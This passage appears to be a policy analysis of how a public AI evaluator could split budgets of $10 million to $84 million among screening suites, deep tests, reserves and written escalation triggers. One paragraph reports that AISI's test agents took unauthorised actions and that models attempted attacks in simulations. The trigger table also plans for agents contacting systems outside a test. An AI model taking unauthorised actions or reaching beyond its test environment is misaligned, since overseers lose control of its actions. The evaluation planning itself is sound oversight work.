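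Under these laws, developers pay for tests that a public evaluator might otherwise have to run, but somebody still has to check the results. Auditors, like red-teaming contractors, may be lenient because they want repeat business. A regulator could avoid this by choosing the auditors and paying them from a fund to which all developers contribute. If six developers each paid $500,000 a year, the fund would receive $3 million, compared with the $10 million allocated to CAISSI.

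The public evaluator also needs to know what the auditors examined. If the auditors only confirm that a company followed its own procedures, their report will not show whether the company's tests could detect a dangerous model. Annual audits will come too late for most release decisions, because new models appear every few weeks.

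## What would a year's plan look like on ten million dollars?

An evaluator with $10 million should probably screen every major model for the three threats that could be catastrophic, test the most worrying models closely, and leave about a seventh of its budget uncommitted. The plan below is illustrative, and changing some of its assumptions would change the advice.

### What the money buys

By IFP's ratios, $10 million divides like this:

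| Item | Cost |
| --- | --- |
| 22 employees at $350,000 each | $7.70M |
| Other overheads | $0.77M |
| Contracts and grants | $0.85M |
| Compute | $0.68M |

A laboratory trial like Active Site's, at $1.9 million, would cost more than the contracts and compute lines together.

The rest of the plan depends on these assumptions:

- Three employees lead and support the others. Three write standards, negotiate access and brief decision-makers, and two maintain a secure test environment. That leaves 14 for testing, each with 44 working weeks a year.
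- Developers release 30 major models a year, 12 of them from the leading companies.
- Screening one model for one threat takes a person-week and $3,000 of compute.
- A new screening suite costs $0.4 million and stays useful for six to twelve months.
- A deep test, which examines one model closely for one threat, takes 20 person-weeks and $20,000 of compute. Five people could finish one in four weeks, just inside a 30-day access window.

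### Three ways to spend it

Each of these plans costs $10 million and uses the same 14 testers.

| | Broad screening | Depth in biology | Tiered testing with a reserve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | 30 models, six threats | 12 models, one threat | 30 models, three threats, plus 11 deep tests |
| Testing staff | 4 run suites, 5 build new ones, 5 check results | 6 run deep tests, 4 build new suites, 4 run a laboratory trial | 6 run and renew suites, 5 run deep tests, 3 in reserve |
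| Contracts | $0.80M for two new suites, $0.05M for experts | $0.50M for the trial, $0.35M for experts | $0.40M for one new suite, $0.25M for experts, $0.20M in reserve |
| Compute | $0.54M for first runs, $0.14M for repeats | $0.24M for deep tests, $0.44M for extra attempts | $0.27M for screening, $0.22M for deep tests, $0.19M in reserve |

The broad plan covers all six of AISI's domains. Running the suites takes only four people, but the evaluator needs about six new suites a year to keep up with saturation in cyber, biology and loss of control.

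The biology plan includes a trial, which the evaluator can afford only if the $1.9 million price includes salaries. In that case, four employees' salaries make up $1.4 million of the price and contracts make up the other $0.5 million. If salaries are extra, the evaluator is $1.4 million short. The Active Site team also needed more than a year, so a new team might have no result to report by December. Luca Righetti suggested in his METR article (2026) that AI companies could pool contributions to pay for trials. That would solve the funding problem, but the evaluator would need to keep control of the design.

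The tiered plan assigns two people to each of the three threats, the minimum suggested earlier. The five-person team can do 11 deep tests a year. With 12 leading models and three threats, it might want to do 36, so it would have to leave some flagged models without a follow-up.

The three people in reserve would do work that can stop at a day's notice, such as deep testing of a model that the screening suite cleared. If unspent money would lapse at the end of the year, the evaluator should start releasing it three months before then.

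A single incident can use up a reserve of this size. AISI's agents took unauthorised actions in July 2026. By late October, AISI had published an incident report, an account of its security changes and an investigation of why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack. It had also built a new evaluation and reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted similar attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Probably no one had budgeted for this work in January.

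### Two surprises

Suppose that in June a new model completes every task in the cyber suite. Something similar happened in 2026, when a Mythos model completed all of AISI's attack simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had changed that to 4.7 months, and then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends. An evaluator that had built enough hard tasks to last a year at the eight-month rate would have used them up in about seven months at the 4.7-month rate.

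Suppose the evaluator responds by building a longer simulated attack, which takes 40 person-weeks, and giving deep tests to the next three leading models, which takes 60. Compute could also run short, because an agent uses billions of tokens on a week-long task, according to AISI. At $1.20 per million tokens, fifty attempts of a billion tokens each would cost $60,000 per model, or $180,000 for three models, which would almost exhaust the tiered plan's compute reserve. At $6 per million, the three models would cost $900,000, more than the whole compute line in any of the plans.

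Suppose instead that in July the leading models start to outscore experts on the biology suite, so the evaluator can't use it to clear any of the six leading models due by December. Under the tiered plan, all six would need deep tests, which would take a total of 120 person-weeks.

| Plan | Cyber jump | Saturated biology suite | What the evaluator would miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broad screening | Staff notice within days but have nothing harder to run | A replacement is due within months, but nobody can follow up on models it fails to clear | How far a model gets in a long attack, and what people can do with its help |
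| Depth in biology | The evaluator depends on other agencies and developers | Little changes, because every leading model gets a deep test anyway | Everything outside biology |
| Tiered testing with a reserve | Reserve staff do two-thirds of the extra work | Deep tests of biology take most of the team's time | Dangerous models that the suites clear, and the three threats it does not screen for |

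The tiered plan could handle either surprise but not both. In half a year, the reserve and the deep-test team can supply 176 person-weeks. The cyber jump would take 100 and the saturated suite 120, which leaves a shortfall of 44 if both happen. The $0.2 million contract reserve would buy about 25 weeks of specialists' time at IFP's rate. IFP notes that other agencies can lend employees to CAISI or pay it for evaluations. It considers these piecemeal solutions, but an evaluator could arrange them in advance as a second reserve.

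The broad plan looks stronger if the five people who check its results move to cyber testing, since together they have 110 person-weeks in half a year. But they would have no experience of running long attack simulations, and nobody would check the results of any other test. The biology plan makes sense only if another agency reliably covers cyber testing. In the United States, the National Security Agency might do this, but the evaluator would need to see its results.

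### Moving trials within a test

An evaluator can also shift effort within a single test as results arrive. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) proposes a way to do this for AI agents by weighing how much a failure would matter against how often the agent has failed so far.

They used 70 customer-service scenarios for an airline, 50 of them from τ-bench (TAU-bench) and 20 of their own. Each scenario gets a fixed impact score before testing:

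- 5 if the agent is expected to do something irreversible;
- 4 if it has to change a record and the task involves payment or confirmation;
- 3 if it has to change a record without either;
- 1 if it only looks something up.

The method, Thompson sampling, dates from 1933. For each scenario, the evaluator keeps a probability distribution over the agent's failure rate. At first, every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The evaluator then repeats four steps:

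1. Draw a random failure rate from each scenario's distribution.
2. Multiply it by the scenario's impact score.
3. Run the scenario with the highest product.
4. Update that scenario's distribution with the result.

In symbols:

V = I × θ

Here I is the impact score and θ is the failure rate drawn at random from Beta(1 + failures, 1 + successes), whose average is (1 + failures) ÷ (2 + trials). This example shows three scenarios partway through a test:

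| Scenario | Impact | Results so far | Average failure rate | Average V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Irreversible cancellation | 5 | 1 failure in 4 | 33% | 1.7 |
| Flight search | 1 | 3 failures in 4 | 67% | 0.7 |
| Booking with payment | 4 | Untested | 50% | 2.0 |

The evaluator will most likely run the booking next, even though the agent has failed most often at the search. Because the draws are random, the evaluator sometimes runs the cancellation instead. As results accumulate, the distributions narrow and the method explores less.

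Maji and Ghose Chowdhury also tested a version that predicts failures in scenarios it has not yet tried. It bases its predictions on which features, such as payments and policy constraints, have accompanied failures so far. Each prediction counts as much as two real trials. If the predicted failure rate for the untested booking is 80%, the method adds 1.6 imaginary failures and 0.4 imaginary successes, which raises the average V from 2.0 to 2.6.

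To compare methods, the researchers recorded 824 trials of an agent based on GPT-4o, then replayed them in 30 different random orders. The agent never failed in 24 of the 70 scenarios. The next table shows the failures each method found, weighted by impact score, as a share of the most that any method could have found with the same number of trials.

| Method | 50 trials | 100 trials | 300 trials | 700 trials |
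| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same number of trials for every scenario | 24.9% | 26.4% | 37.0% | 81.2% |
| Simple rule: impact × observed failure rate | 82.1% | 81.3% | 82.5% | 99.9% |
| Thompson sampling | 81.8% | 77.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |
| Thompson sampling with predictions | 86.1% | 79.7% | 90.1% | 99.7% |

With 50 trials, the version with predictions found about 3.5 times as much as equal allocation. It used 2.8% of its trials on scenarios that never failed, compared with 34.2%. It also found five times as much per dollar, though that figure includes only the cost of the simulated customer, not the agent's.

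Most of the improvement comes from considering impact and past failures at all, so a small evaluator could get most of the benefit from a spreadsheet. With 50 trials, the simple rule, which picks a scenario at random 10% of the time, was only 4 percentage points behind Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling's advantage was clearest at 300 and 500 trials.

The scoring also inflates the results of every adaptive method, because it counts repeats of the same failure. A method can score well by rerunning a scenario that has already failed until the recorded trials run out. The tenth failure of the same kind rarely changes an evaluator's decision. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that finding more failures does not necessarily mean finding more varied ones. An evaluator could fix this by giving no credit for failures it has already confirmed.

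Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, also found that simple rules do well. They used recorded results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard to compare cheap ways of choosing among coding agents. Their best method was successive halving, which spends the same amount on every remaining candidate, drops the worse half and repeats. On SWE-bench, testing all 34 candidates on every task would have cost about $5,400. After spending $354, successive halving chose an agent that was affordable and statistically indistinguishable from the best affordable one 80% of the time. More complicated rules gave no consistent improvement. The advantage of successive halving shrank when the researchers assumed, realistically, that nobody knows what an attempt will cost until it ends.

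A public evaluator could use successive halving for elicitation. With eight combinations of prompts and tools to try, it could run all eight on 5 tasks, the best four on 10 more and the best two on another 20. That takes 120 attempts, while running all eight on all 35 tasks would take 280.

### Does this work for whole threat domains?

The method would work badly, for several reasons, if the evaluator treated cyber, biology and loss of control as three scenarios and used it to divide the year's staff among them.

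The tiered plan produces too few results to learn from. It has 11 deep tests, or fewer than four per threat, while the airline study had 824 trials. By the time the evaluator had learned much about a threat, new models would have made the early results out of date.

The evaluator also needs a threat model to connect a model's score on a virology test to a disaster, because passing the test hurts nobody. No such link is needed when an airline agent cancels the wrong booking, since that failure is itself the harm.

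The impact scores are the biggest problem. In the airline study the highest score is five times the lowest, but Threat B in the earlier example would cost 1,000 times as much as Threat A. If 20 tests for B in a row find nothing, the method's average estimate of B's failure rate falls to 4.5%, which multiplied by $1 trillion is $45 billion. The figure for A can never exceed $1 billion, even if every test for it finds a danger, so the method would still choose B at least 98% of the time.

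Tax authorities face a related problem, because they want to audit the people who owe the most but also need to know how common underpayment is. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) studied methods like these for US Internal Revenue Service audits. Always choosing the most promising cases substantially biased estimates of overall non-compliance. Favouring uncertain cases led to more audits of high earners but did not bring in more money. The paper found that a single system combining random and targeted audits could raise revenue efficiently while keeping its estimates accurate.

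An evaluator could apply that idea within a test suite of 780 attempts. It could choose a fifth of them, 156, at random and use the results to estimate the model's overall success rate to within about 8 percentage points, assuming the attempts are independent. It could direct the other 624 towards the most serious dangers. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury likewise recommend separate budgets for finding failures and for measuring reliability.

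They also warn that a scenario with few trials is unexamined by that method at that budget, not "verified safe". The same is true of a whole threat. The biology plan's evaluator will find no cyber danger all year because it doesn't test for any. Its annual report should list the threats and models it did not test, so that readers don't assume they were found safe.

Minimum shares and written triggers are a better way to divide staff among domains. Managers can follow them even when they have very few results, and a minister can check that they did.

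### Written triggers

The evaluator should write its rules before the first model arrives, because staff who have spent months on a test will be reluctant to drop it, and a developer will argue with any result that leads to more testing. In this table, the "clearance level" is the score above which a suite can no longer rule out danger.

| Decision | Trigger | Action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Escalate | A model completes a critical task in two separate attempts, or scores above or less than 12 points below the clearance level | Start a deep test within a week, or record publicly that there was no capacity |
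| Stop early | The range of plausible scores is less than 5 points wide and entirely below the escalation range; if success is below 1%, the range must be less than 1 point wide | Move the remaining attempts to the hardest unsolved tasks |
| Order a replacement | The best score reaches the level given by the formula below | Commission a harder suite |
| Retire | Models from two leading developers exceed the clearance level, and transcripts show that they did not cheat | Use the suite only for weaker models |
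| Release the reserve | An escalated model has no free team, or an official with a decision to make asks an unforeseen question | The director assigns staff within two days |
| Suspend | An agent contacts any system outside the test | Stop all related runs immediately |

The 12-point margin comes from a calculation by Srinivasan and Menzies. For a difference between two agents on the same tasks to be statistically significant, one agent must pass at least six tasks that the other fails, with no tasks going the other way. The smallest detectable gap is therefore 6 ÷ n, where n is the number of tasks. For a 50-task suite that is 12 points, so a smaller change should not be a reason to reassign staff. This is the best case, and the gap between real agents usually has to be larger to be significant.

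The stopping rule uses settings from AISI's tool for reducing repeated attempts. According to *Knowing When to Stop*, the tool normally stops testing when a 97% interval is less than 5 percentage points wide, but it treats the interval as five times wider when the success rate is below 1%. By a simple calculation that ignores differences between tasks, about 70 failures in a row would satisfy the ordinary rule and about 350 would satisfy the stricter one. At $10 an attempt, the 280 extra attempts would cost about $2,800.

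Even the stricter rule needs care. In one simulation, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. The main experiment never triggered the rule, because even the weakest model succeeded about 5% of the time, but a separate analysis did examine it. AISI suggests first running the tool in "shadow mode", in which the full test continues while the tool records when it would have stopped the test. A new evaluator could do this for six months and compare the scores at those stopping points with the full test scores.

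Stopping an evaluation early saves money but can also lead to worse decisions. In one of Srinivasan and Menzies' tests on SWE-bench, an early-stopping rule saved 16% of the evaluation budget, but the share of good choices fell from 76% to 61%.

The rule for ordering a replacement depends on how long one takes to build:

Order when the best score reaches T − r × L

T is the clearance level, r is how many points the best score gains each month, and L is the number of months needed to build the next suite. If T is 70%, scores rise by 4 points a month and building takes five months, the evaluator should order the next suite when the best score reaches 50%. DualChem took 20 months from agreement to release. With that delay the formula gives −10%, so the evaluator would have to order the next suite before any model scores above zero on the current one.

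When a trigger requires more staff, the evaluator should use the reserve first, then postpone the deep test whose result is least likely to change a decision. It should not reassign either of the two people covering each catastrophic threat. Larger changes, such as moving a deep-test post from cyber to biology, can wait for the twice-yearly review.

### With $28 million or $84 million

Congress has not settled how much the American center should get. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously advanced a bill that would authorise $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. He said it was not yet possible to know how much the center needs.

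With the $28 million that NIST requested, the evaluator could employ about 62 people. If 18 of them did the supporting work, 44 would be free for testing:

- 12 to run and renew the screening suites;
- 16 to run deep tests;
- 4 to run a laboratory trial;
- 4 to red-team safeguards;
- 8 in reserve.

The 16 could do about 35 deep tests a year, nearly enough to test all 12 leading models for all three threats. This is the biggest improvement over the $10 million plan, which leaves most combinations of model and threat unexamined. The $2.4 million contracts line would also cover the trial, even if the trial's price excludes salaries. But the increase is far from certain. NIST asked for it in a budget that would cut funding for its laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, and the House version gave those programmes slightly less than that.

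With $84 million and about 185 employees, the evaluator could cover all six domains and run two trials a year, which would take $3.8 million of its $7.1 million contract budget. Many more deep tests of the same 12 models would add little. At this size, hiring and access would probably limit the evaluator more than money. The House bill caps the number of "critical technical experts" the center could hire, and Obernolte withdrew an amendment to remove that cap.

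The next table shows which assumption matters most. It gives the extra yearly cost of keeping the $10 million tiered plan's coverage if one assumption is wrong.

| Assumption | In the plan | If it were | Extra cost per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of a new suite | $0.4M | $2.9M | $11.3M |
| Cost of an employee | $350,000 | $500,000 | $3.3M |
| Price of compute | As above | Five times as high | $2.0M |
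| Useful life of a suite | 8 months | 4 months | $1.8M |
| Work per deep test | 20 person-weeks | 40 person-weeks | $1.8M |
| Major models per year | 30 | 60 | $1.0M |

The cost of a new suite changes the plan most. The two figures are the published prices of the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, so both are realistic. The tiered plan needs about 4.5 new suites a year if each lasts eight months. At $2.9 million each, they would cost $13 million, more than the whole $10 million budget and nearly half of a $28 million one. An evaluator with $84 million could pay for them with about half of the $24.6 million that IFP sets aside for developing tests and standards. An evaluator with $10 million should agree on a price limit before it commissions a suite. If nobody can build the suite for that price, it should borrow a partner's test or drop that threat from its screening.
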